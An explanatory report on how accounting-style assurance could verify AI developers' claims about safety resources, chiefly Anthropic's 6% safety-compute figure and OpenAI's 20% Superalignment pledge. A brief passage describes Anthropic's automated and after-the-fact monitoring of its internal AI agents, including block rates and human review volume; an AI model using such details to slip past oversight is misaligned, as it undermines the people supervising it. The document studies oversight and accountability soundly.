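# What Independent Assurance Can Verify About AI Developers' Claims on Safety Resources

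## What does it mean to have a company's claim independently assured?

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week of July had gone to safety work (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). Legislators, investors and rival developers might all want to act on a figure like this, but they can't check it because the company holds the records behind it. The accounting profession addresses this problem through independent assurance, in which an outside practitioner gathers evidence about a statement that someone else has prepared and reports a conclusion on it for the statement's readers.

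Before a reader can rely on the 6%, it first needs a settled meaning. Press accounts of the same announcement gave it at least three. Soni wrote that the share rose to 12% for research that AI carried out. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", which is a narrower activity than safety work and, read literally, a share of a larger total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* described the 12% as the part of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, which is not a measure of safety work. A practitioner who confirmed one of these versions would not have confirmed the other two.

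Once the claim's meaning is clear, readers still need a reason to think Anthropic counted correctly, and that reason should come from someone who gains nothing from a higher number. It also helps to know how thoroughly that person checked.

### Three parties, and what they work with

*The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists three parties to an assurance engagement: the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. Here, the responsible party is the AI developer, which prepares the figure and is accountable for it. The practitioner, commonly called an auditor, is the independent person or firm that tests the figure. The intended users are the people who read it.

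At least one of those users has to be someone other than the developer. If Anthropic hired a firm to review its computing records and wanted the findings only for its own managers, the result would not be an assurance engagement, however good the firm's work was. The developer also has to acknowledge its responsibility for the information. The company, not the practitioner, is therefore responsible for the 6% figure and for what it counted as safety work, even if that choice was odd.

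The parties work with a subject matter, a set of criteria and a management assertion. The subject matter is what the figure describes, in this case what Anthropic's chips were doing from July 13 to July 20, the sample week in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The criteria are the written rules for turning that activity into a number. They define which projects count as safety work, which computing belongs in the total, which days are covered and what unit is used. Anthropic has disclosed one such rule. According to Soni, when computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and it called its figures conservative for that reason. The rule helps, but someone still has to judge what "equally" means for a given project.

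In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a full definition of the work that makes models more capable. They concede that the boundaries are fuzzy, and say that reasonable experts should largely agree on how any definition classifies cases. Similarly, a company's claim can be assured only if two competent practitioners who apply the criteria to the same records would reach roughly the same number.

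The management assertion is the company's written statement that the figure is correct when measured by the criteria, and it is the only statement the practitioner tests. A hypothetical assertion for the running example is: "From July 13 to July 20, 2026, 6% of the GPU-hours that the company used for AI research and development went to projects that meet the attached definition of safety work." A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

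A company that writes its own criteria can write flattering ones and then receive a clean report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI developers' safety and security practices in general, argues that auditors should be able to define the metrics themselves instead of validating whatever approach the company has picked. The concern is fair, and assurance practice addresses only part of it. A practitioner should decline an engagement whose criteria are plainly unsuitable, and readers must be able to see the criteria so that they can discount the figure if they find the definition of safety work too generous. But a practitioner could still issue a clean report on a figure based on a poor definition, and be correct that the figure meets the criteria.

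ICAEW also lists sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report among the elements of every assurance engagement. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the evidence for computing power into two parts. The auditor has to establish that the computing power they can see is split as the company claims, and that the company has no other computing power they can't see. An auditor who checked only the split could confirm an account that was accurate but covered only part of the company's computing power.

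### Limited and reasonable assurance

Practitioners give assurance at two levels. For reasonable assurance, they test extensively enough to give a positive opinion that the figure is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they test less and conclude, in negative form, that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. Neither level provides certainty. An error is material if it could change a reader's decision, so it would hardly matter if the 6% should have been 5.9%, but it probably would if it should have been 2%. The general international standard for assurance over anything other than historical financial information is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013).

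### Audits, evaluations, certificates and agreed-upon procedures

Assurance of a company's claim most closely resembles an audit of financial statements. ICAEW places audits, reviews and ISAE 3000 engagements within a single framework, and the names depend on the subject. For historical financial information, reasonable assurance is called an audit and limited assurance is called a review, according to Masomo Msingi's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*. An audit of a developer's accounts would test what the company spent on computing but not normally what the computing was for, since ordinary accounts have no line for safety work. The accounts could therefore pass an audit even if the developer's safety figure was wrong by a factor of three.

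Financial auditors also have an advantage because accounting standards supply their criteria. For a safety share, the company and the practitioner would have to develop criteria almost from scratch. An accounting firm would probably also need outside specialists who know how a computing cluster records its jobs. IAASB (2026) amended several standards, including ISAE 3000 (Revised), to reflect new ethics rules on using external experts. The amendments apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

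Model evaluations test what an AI model does, such as whether it deceives its users or helps with a cyberattack. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation METR among the outside bodies that have tested its models. Assurance over the 6% would instead cover the company's use of its chips, so neither kind of check can replace the other. A developer could report its safety spending accurately and still release a dangerous model, or spend very little and release a safe one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues consider evaluations insufficient on their own to support all of a company's safety and security claims, because risk also arises from its hardware and governance.

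Certification bodies check whether a product or an organisation's procedures conform to a published standard, and issue a certificate if they do. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A customer can take such a certificate as evidence that a developer has a process for assigning resources to safety. The certificate doesn't support a claim about the amount assigned, because a company might hold the same one whether it devoted 6% or 0.6% of its resources to safety.

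Agreed-upon procedures are the easiest of the four to mistake for assurance, because the same firms do the work and the report looks similar. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. For example, the practitioner might pick 50 computing jobs labelled as safety work and find a matching project description for 47 of them. The reader has to decide whether that is good enough. The practitioner can start without anyone having to settle what "safety work" means, which is an advantage here. But a hurried reader may see an accounting firm's name and assume that the firm has vouched for the figure.

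### What "compute" means

Compute is the processing capacity that a developer uses to train, study and run its models. Much of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, and the rest from similar chips that Google, Amazon and others have designed for AI. A thousand GPUs running for a day provide 24,000 GPU-hours. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic had the use of about 1.19 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025, a unit based on the capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip. Running nonstop for a week, that capacity would provide roughly 200 million GPU-hours. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 842,000 to 1.717 million H100-equivalents, so for an outsider even the total is uncertain by a factor of about two.

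Developers divide this capacity broadly between research and development and serving customers. Research and development includes running experiments, preparing data and training new models. Serving customers means running finished models to answer their requests, which is called inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its capacity roughly evenly in 2025 and gave research a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports about 2025. It counts the $4.1 billion spent on training models as research, and derives a figure of $2.7 billion for inference from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Research would then account for about 60% of the total, which is a sensible but very indirect estimate.

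The division matters because Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. Dean and Larsen (2026) want developers to publish breakdowns of this kind, and they give a hypothetical example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In it, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute, other research 4%, serving customers 21% and classifiers that detect misuse 4%, while 7% is idle. Other research is therefore 4% of total compute but about 6% of research compute.

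No single meter records a developer's total compute use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, as Epoch AI notes, and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Within each company, many teams use the rented capacity at once. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments and other work, so an auditor could not account for most of that spending by examining final runs alone.

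The chips also differ. Dean and Larsen's sample log has entries for Nvidia's GB200 and H100, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2, and an hour on one can yield more computation than an hour on another. Comparing them requires a common unit. One such unit is the H100-equivalent, which rates each chip's performance against that of the H100, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains. If a developer's safety teams worked mostly on older, slower chips, a count of raw GPU-hours would overstate their share of computation. Epoch AI adds that final training runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so the same spending can buy different amounts of computation. Dollars, GPU-hours and computation performed could give three different percentages for the same week, so the criteria have to specify which measure to use.

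### The 2020 call for verifiable claims

The idea that AI developers should make claims outsiders can check is older than any of these figures. Its main early statement was *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), written by a large group from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including several people at OpenAI. Technology companies had by then adopted many sets of ethics principles, but the paper objected that these were not binding and that outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following them. It contrasted this with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions surrounding an aircraft manufacturer rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

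"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. "6% of our research compute went to safety work this week" can meet that definition once its terms are defined, but "We take safety seriously" does not. The paper did not require mathematical proof, and it recognized that the attainable degree of certainty would vary from one claim to another. This is close to how accountants think about levels of assurance.

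Two of the group's ten recommendations directly concern resource figures. One was for a task force to study how third parties could audit AI systems and who would pay for it. The other was for what the group called high-precision compute measurement, in which one or more AI laboratories would estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail and report on whether others could adopt the method. The aim was to make claims about computing power more valuable and easier to compare. Checking the 6% figure would be a larger task, because it involves drawing many boundaries across a company's whole research programme over a week, rather than around one project. The group wrote mainly about claims that AI systems are safe, secure, fair or private, rather than about safety budgets, and warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

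Anthropic has since described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also grants that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on people than on chips (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company to monitor metrics such as these. Evaluators with that access could gather much of the evidence that a practitioner would want. Their work would become assurance in the accountant's sense if they tested a written assertion against stated criteria and reported a conclusion to readers outside the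 company.

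## What have AI developers said about their safety resources?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety resources in July 2023, three years before Anthropic's 6% figure. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. The team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

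### What the 20% pledge left open

The pledge is hard to check because OpenAI didn't explain what it meant by "secured". The word could cover only the chips that the company was using in July 2023, or it could include capacity that cloud providers had agreed to supply later, which might be a much larger amount. The announcement also gave no unit, so the 20% could refer to chips, GPU-hours, dollars or computation performed.

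"To date" is clearer because it fixes the base at July 2023, so anything OpenAI acquired afterwards would not increase the amount it had committed. The four years run to July 2027, but the announcement contained no schedule for that period.

OpenAI pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, a narrower purpose than safety in general. It described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. On a plain reading, compute spent on stopping ChatGPT from helping fraudsters wouldn't count. But OpenAI didn't reserve the compute for one team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up and deploying them. Deployment work is hard to separate from ordinary product work, since applying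 an alignment method to a commercial model also improves the product.

People soon shortened the pledge. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), without specifying that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Because this omits "to date", a reader could easily take it to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would acquire by 2027.

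### How much compute the pledge could mean

The difference between these readings is large because AI developers' computing capacity grows quickly. Let C be the compute that OpenAI could use in one year at its July 2023 level, and suppose that its compute triples every year. Over the four years it would have C, 3C, 9C and 27C, or 40C in total. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of OpenAI's actual capacity.

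If the pledge means a fifth of one year's compute at the 2023 level, OpenAI could meet it by setting aside an amount equal to 5% of its 2023 compute in each of four years. If its total compute triples every year, that amount would be 5% of the total in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and about 0.2% in the fourth. Over the whole period, OpenAI would keep its promise by devoting 0.5% of its compute to superintelligence alignment.

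The Superalignment team never received a clear metric for the promise, according to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a report for Fortune. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. The table applies these readings to the hypothetical company and adds the one a newspaper reader might have assumed.

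| Reading of the pledge | Total owed | Share of first year's compute | Share of fourth year's compute | Share over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's compute at the 2023 level, spread evenly | 0.2C | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| The same amount, with 0.01C in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth | 0.2C | 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity in every year | 0.8C | 20% | 0.7% | 2% |
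| A fifth of all compute as it grows | 8C | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. Slower growth would narrow the gap but not close it. If compute only doubled each year, 0.2C would still be 1.3% of the four-year total. The reading that yields 8C conflicts with the words "to date", so OpenAI could fairly reject it. The other three readings are defensible, and an outsider can't choose between them from the announcement.

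Under the back-loaded reading, a company that had supplied almost nothing by the end of the third year could say it was on schedule, and nobody could prove otherwise until July 2027.

### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months. Sutskever and Leike had both just resigned, and about 25 people remained. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

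Kahn spoke to a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The team instead got a much smaller allocation through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the sources said that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

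The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned. One said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

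This is good evidence that the team received little compute. The sources agreed on the main point, and they spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company. Their accounts are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge, because the announcement allowed other teams to contribute, and people familiar with one team's work may not have known what others spent on superintelligence alignment. If OpenAI owed 0.05C a year, it would have owed only about 0.04C by the time it disbanded the team, so the team might have received everything due to it without ever getting close to 20%.

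The refused requests are still evidence against OpenAI. If the company had intended to supply most of the compute later, it would presumably have had a plan, which managers could have shown the team when they refused a request. Kahn's sources described no such plan. An auditor would ask for any such plan, the quarterly budgets and the record of flex requests.

An unsigned 2026 web page, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, gives a more specific figure, putting the actual allocation at between 1% and 2%, often on the company's oldest hardware. The page appears to summarize an 18,000-word New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #16*. An unsigned summary is weak evidence for the figure, which, like the pledge, doesn't specify a total or a period. If it means 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute during the team's first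 year, it is well below the 5% that an even schedule required, but it matches the back-loaded schedule that Kahn's source described. If the team did often get the oldest hardware, its share of computation would be smaller than its share of chips.

### How OpenAI restated the pledge

Later in 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". That wording is broader than the pledge, which was to dedicate 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 to superintelligence alignment.

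OpenAI's reply again specified what the 20 percent was a share of, describing a multi-year commitment to AI safety amounting to "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured". It still described the purpose broadly, saying that it had always intended the commitment to apply to safety efforts across the company, not just to a specific team, and that it continued to uphold it. Altman made the same point in public, describing safety efforts "across the entire company".

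The 2023 announcement partly supports this account. It said that many teams would contribute, so critics overstate the commitment when they treat the 20% as promised to the Superalignment team alone. But the announcement separated superintelligence alignment from OpenAI's other safety work, and the letter merged them. "Multi-year" also removes the deadline set by "four years."

The change of purpose could reverse an auditor's conclusion. Suppose OpenAI has to use 0.2C by July 2027, and by then it has used 0.05C on superintelligence alignment and 0.3C on filtering misuse, testing current models and similar work. It would have missed the pledge it announced in 2023 but exceeded the version it described in 2024. An auditor would therefore have to get OpenAI to put one version in writing before testing anything.

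The statement that OpenAI "continues to uphold" the commitment is also hard to test, because the commitment has no schedule. A company can truthfully say this at almost any time before the deadline, regardless of how much it has spent.

### Anthropic's measured week

Anthropic's figures of 6% for AI research as a whole and 12% for AI-driven research cover a week that had already ended, so they are easier to check than OpenAI's pledge. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of what counted as safety work.

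Infobae also describes the 12% more fully than the English-language accounts do, as the share of research compute directed by AI agents that went to safety projects. The descriptions in Mint and Business Today are consistent with this, so it is more likely than the reading in EconoTimes, though Infobae, Mint and Business Today may all have drawn on the same announcement.

As Infobae reads the figures, safety projects used 6% of all Anthropic's research compute and 12% of the compute for research that AI agents directed. The AI-directed research can't have used more than about half of the total, because 12% of any larger portion would exceed 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, its safety projects would account for 3% of all research compute. The other 3% would come from the remaining three-quarters, where the safety share would be 4%. Without knowing the size of the AI-directed portion,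 a reader can't tell how much the safety share differs between the two kinds of research.

The same announcement says that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. That number does not fill the gap, because it is a share of work in August and the 12% is a share of compute in July. A task that takes Claude an afternoon of writing may use far less compute than a single training run. According to Mint, Anthropic produced the 26% by examining Slack messages and other internal documents, and used a scale on which "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

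Ghaffary, writing in Bloomberg, also changed the size of the claim by applying both percentages to all of Anthropic's computing resources. If research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute, as Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest, then 6% of research compute would be 3.6% of all compute. Bloomberg's wording, taken literally, would therefore overstate the lower figure by two-thirds.

Bloomberg's phrase "safety monitoring" may have come from another part of the announcement. Anthropic reported that an automated monitor checks every action by the AI agents on its most-used internal platform before the action goes ahead. The monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards, and people look at about 50 of its highest-priority cases a week. These figures describe how much checking takes place, but not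 the resources it uses. The monitors must use some compute, and the criteria for the 6% would have to specify whether that compute belongs in the safety total.

One week is also a small sample. Safety research generally needs less compute than training the largest models, as Infobae notes, so the safety share depends heavily on what else is running. If safety projects use 6 million of 100 million GPU-hours one week, and a large training run adds 50 million to the total the next, the safety share falls from 6% to 4% even though safety projects use the same amount of compute. Anthropic plans to publish its metrics regularly, according to Mint. A series of weeks would be much more informative and would make it harder for a company to choose a flattering week.

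The dates also need to be more precise. The period from July 13 to July 20, 2026 covers eight days if it includes July 20 and seven if it doesn't. The difference probably wouldn't matter for a percentage, but it would change any total in GPU-hours.

Anthropic's rule for dual-purpose work lowers its safety share, which gives the company some reason to call its figures conservative, although the boundary between safety and other work is disputed. Other counting rules could raise the share. For example, a developer that left idle chips or failed jobs out of its research total would report a higher percentage for the same safety work. A practitioner would therefore have to examine all the counting rules before agreeing that a figure was conservative overall.

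Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow AI development. EconoTimes reports that the measures Anthropic discussed include reserving resources for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. If a developer promised to reserve a minimum share for safety, the measurement would be used to check whether it kept that promise, and the developer would have a much stronger reason to be generous in what it counts as safety work.

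### Moved staff, moved compute and planned spending

Other claims concern a change in resources. In August 2026 Altman spoke of moving compute toward safety, and Anthropic has transferred about 150 product engineers. Such claims are easy to understand and may describe a real sacrifice, because the compute and engineers could otherwise have gone to products. But readers can't tell from the size of a move how much the company now devotes to safety, or how long the change will last.

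For the engineers, duration matters most. Moving 150 people for one month supplies 12.5 person-years of work, while moving them for a year supplies 150. What each engineer did before and after the transfer also matters, since someone who was already securing a product might change managers and keep much the same tasks. Compute can move back even more easily than people. A developer could shift chips to safety in August, announce it, and return them to product work in October without having said anything false.

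Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion, an arrangement that also bears on whether Accenture could act as an independent check on Anthropic. The criteria would need to state the period, since $1 billion over five years would be $200 million a year, and whether staff time, discounted services and previously planned spending count toward the total. They would also need a rule for payments between the partners. If one firm spent part of its $1 billion on the other's services, and the other then spent that money on the project, adding the two sums would count it twice.

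Some sacrifices for safety don't appear in any of these totals. In a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, who had criticized Anthropic over a leaked draft bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed decisions that he thought showed the company's seriousness. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list included delaying the release of its Mythos model, filtering aggressively for biological risks, and contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Thezvi, who often criticizes Anthropic, agreed that its decisions had come at substantial cost. A delayed release costs a company revenue but uses no extra GPU-hours or staff, so a developer could make a large sacrifice for safety and still report a low safety share. The stock contribution is large and easy to verify, but a public benefit fund may spend its money on things unrelated to AI safety. Readers of claims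 like these now include potential investors, since Anthropic has filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow AI progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It may help outsiders judge how quickly models are improving, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on making them safe.

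Comparing Anthropic with Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would require figures that all four companies produced under the same rules. Anthropic has encouraged other developers to publish comparable measurements, and Business Today reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method. Until there is one, a developer that reports a safety share of 10% might be doing less safety work than one that reports 5%. Questionnaires such as the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI developers can help by asking every company the same questions, but the answers remain the companies' own statements unless someone tests them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that developers should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure that models are safe, according to Ghaffary. That is not a claim about resources, and Meta could follow the advice fully without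 disclosing what it spends on safety.

### Which claims could a company assert now?

AI developers' claims about their safety resources fall into four kinds: measurements of a past period, counts of current staff, reallocations, and pledges about the future. The differences matter because a practitioner can test only written assertions about things for which evidence already exists.

Anthropic's 6% is the closest of these claims to being ready for assurance because it is an estimate for a week that has already ended. Anthropic's management could sign an assertion now if it attached a full definition of safety work, stated the unit and the exact hours covered, and still had the underlying records. The 12% would also need a definition of AI-driven research. A job that an agent launches on its own initiative clearly qualifies, but a job that it launches because a researcher told it to might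 not.

A company can also assert how many people work on safety. A usable assertion would give the number of full-time equivalents who met a written definition of safety staff on a stated date. The date is essential because the Superalignment team, for example, had about 25 members until OpenAI told them it was disbanding the team, and a headcount from the week before would have been accurate but almost useless. Counting the members of one team would also have missed people doing relevant work elsewhere, since Kahn mentions at least six other safety researchers who had recently left OpenAI from different teams.

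Verifying a reallocation requires evidence from before and after the move. Anthropic could assert today that it had transferred about 150 engineers between two dates, and a practitioner could check their previous and current assignments. An assertion that the transfer had increased Anthropic's safety staff would require more evidence, because other people might have left safety work in the same months. To make Altman's statement about compute verifiable, OpenAI would have to say how much it moved, from what, to what and when. If it kept no record of the earlier allocation, a practitioner could confirm only how the compute is allocated now.

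While a pledge still has time left to run, a company can't assert that it has fulfilled the pledge, but it can assert what it has done so far. Anthropic and Accenture could each state how much of their expected $1 billion they had spent by a given date. OpenAI could do the same for its 20% pledge if it first chose one interpretation of it. A hypothetical assertion might read: "By September 30, 2026, the company had used 60% of the GPU-hours that it pledged in July 2023 to superintelligence alignment, as the attached criteria define them." OpenAI would have to disclose its July 2023 compute base in those criteria so that readers could calculate how much compute it still had to provide.

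## How does a limited-assurance engagement work?

Suppose Anthropic signs the assertion that 6% of its research GPU-hours in the July sample week went to safety work, and an accounting firm agrees to give limited assurance on it. In most countries, the firm would probably work under ISAE 3000 (Revised) or a national version of it. An American firm would probably follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), under which a limited-assurance engagement is called a "review" and a reasonable-assurance one an "examination".

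Both sets of rules are changing slowly. The 2013 text of ISAE 3000 (Revised) still applies, and the amendments on external experts take effect this December. AICPA's current rules for reviews are in its 2020 Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements (SSAE) No. 22. AICPA proposed a wider revision in February 2026 and related amendments in March (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026). If AICPA adopts the revision, it will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029, though firms could use it earlier (RSM, *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*, 2026).

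### Accepting the work

The practitioner first decides whether to accept the engagement. The IAASB's standard ISAE 3000 requires a subject matter that can be identified and measured consistently, suitable criteria that the intended users can see, and a reasonable expectation of getting the evidence. The engagement also needs a rational purpose. For limited assurance, this includes an expectation that the work will raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". If a precondition is missing and the parties can't fix it, the practitioner must decline unless the law requires the engagement.

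A practitioner would have to turn the work down if the developer refused in advance to show any project descriptions and the practitioner did not expect to be able to reach a conclusion without them. The practitioner should also consider what the developer has left out. For example, a developer might ask for assurance on safety's share of its AI-directed research (12%) but not on safety's share of all its research (6%). The IAASB advises practitioners in this position to consider whether the company has more significant programs with worse results that it isn't reporting.

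A company whose definitions are too vague for reasonable assurance can't get limited assurance instead, because the subject matter and criteria must be suitable at both levels. IAASB also expressly rejects inadequate evidence as a reason for changing an engagement from reasonable to limited assurance.

The parties also have to decide who measures the subject matter. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner measures it, and the practitioner tests the result. If outside evaluators calculated the safety share themselves from Anthropic's raw records, that would be a direct engagement. It would still be a direct engagement if Anthropic signed a statement accepting responsibility for their number.

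The developer, a legislature or a group of intended users can hire the practitioner. But without the developer's cooperation, a practitioner hired by outsiders may be unable to get the records or signed statements the work requires.

### Suitable criteria

The IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. They must be relevant, so that the figure helps its intended users make decisions, and complete, so that the figure leaves out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. They must be reliable, so that different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. They must also be neutral, or free from bias, and understandable to the people who will read the figure.

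These characteristics can conflict. "Employees whose manager is the head of safety" is a very reliable definition of safety staff, because two practitioners with the same organization chart would get the same number. But it isn't very relevant if half the people doing safety research report to someone else. "Employees whose work makes AI safer" is more relevant but much less reliable. The practitioner has to judge how much weight to give each characteristic, which is hardest when defining safety work.

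The origin of the criteria affects how closely the practitioner must examine them. The IAASB lets practitioners presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognized expert body that followed a transparent process, unless there are signs to the contrary. This presumption doesn't cover criteria that a company wrote for its own report, which are unsuitable if the resulting figure or assurance report misleads the intended users. The IAASB considers it desirable for the users, or whoever hired the practitioner, to acknowledge that specially written criteria suit the users' purposes. A developer reporting a safety share could, for example, show its draft definition to legislators or outside researchers before anyone calculates the percentage.

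If a practitioner accepts the work and then discovers that the criteria are unsuitable, the practitioner has to consider withdrawing. A practitioner who stays can no longer give a clean conclusion.

### How large an error matters

The practitioner also needs to decide how large an error would be material. ISAE 3000 prescribes no percentage. Suppose the practitioner chooses a tolerance of 5% of the reported figure. For a reported share of 6%, that is 0.3 percentage points, so the true share could be between 5.7% and 6.3% without making the claim materially wrong. The report should explain that the 5% is relative to the reported figure, because a reader who took it to mean percentage points would think the true share could be anything from 1% to 11%.

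A safety share is much more sensitive to errors in the safety hours than to errors in the total. Suppose a company reports 6 million GPU-hours of safety work out of 100 million GPU-hours of research, a share of 6%. If 300,000 of the safety hours were product work, the true share would be 5.7%. The company would have to omit about 5.3 million hours of research from the total to cause the same error. Each hour of other research wrongly labelled as safety work therefore distorts the share roughly 17 times as much as an hour of research left out of the total.

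Small errors can also combine into a material one. If safety work actually used 5.82 million hours out of a total of 103 million, each of the company's numbers would be off by about 3%. Neither error would be material alone, but the true share would be about 5.65%, which is outside the range. The IAASB therefore suggests that practitioners plan their tests around an amount smaller than materiality, and requires them to keep a running list of uncorrected errors that aren't clearly trivial.

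The 5% tolerance has to reflect how readers would use the reported share. If developers had agreed to devote at least 6% of their research compute to safety, a true share of 5.9% would break the agreement despite being within the tolerance. IAASB lists this kind of breach among the qualitative factors that practitioners should consider, along with whether an error was deliberate and how it relates to what the company previously told users. If readers only wanted to know whether a developer's share was closer to 5% or to 20%, a tolerance of 0.3 points would be needlessly strict.

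Trends need a tighter tolerance than single figures. Suppose the company reports a safety share of 6% one quarter and 6.5% the next, with a relative tolerance of 5% each time. The true shares could be 6.3% and 6.2%, so the company could receive two clean reports and announce an increase when the share had fallen.

Materiality is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what readers need. In a limited-assurance engagement, the practitioner runs a greater risk of missing a material error but doesn't tolerate larger errors.

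### Looking for likely errors

In a limited-assurance engagement, the practitioner learns enough about the subject to identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely, and concentrates on those. The practitioner must also consider how the company prepared the figure. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must assess the risks more thoroughly, evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls, and confirm that the company has put them into practice. An internal control over the 6% might require a second person to approve every change to a project's safety label.

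The arithmetic above suggests that the labels on the largest safety projects deserve the most attention, followed by any group of chips that the company might have left out of the total.

Much of the work usually consists of inquiry and analytical procedures. Inquiry means asking people questions, such as who decided that a project counted as safety work and whether anyone disagreed. Analytical procedures test whether the numbers fit with other information. For example, if the company's safety teams doubled in size over a year while their compute use rose tenfold, the practitioner would ask why.

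IAASB says that practitioners giving limited assurance may use analytical procedures based on expectations about trends and ratios that aren't precise enough to identify a material misstatement. They may also use more aggregated data, such as quarterly instead of monthly figures. Suppose the safety share had been between 5% and 7% in each of the previous eight weeks. A reported 6% would fit that pattern even if the true share were 5.5%, an error that is material under the 5% tolerance. To detect it, the practitioner would have to examine individual jobs.

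American practitioners can't rely on inquiry alone in a review. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) explains that the proposed AICPA rules reaffirm this, and that practitioners would need other procedures if the subject isn't numerical enough for analytical ones. Unlike in an examination, practitioners doing a review would not have to obtain evidence that the information they use is accurate and complete.

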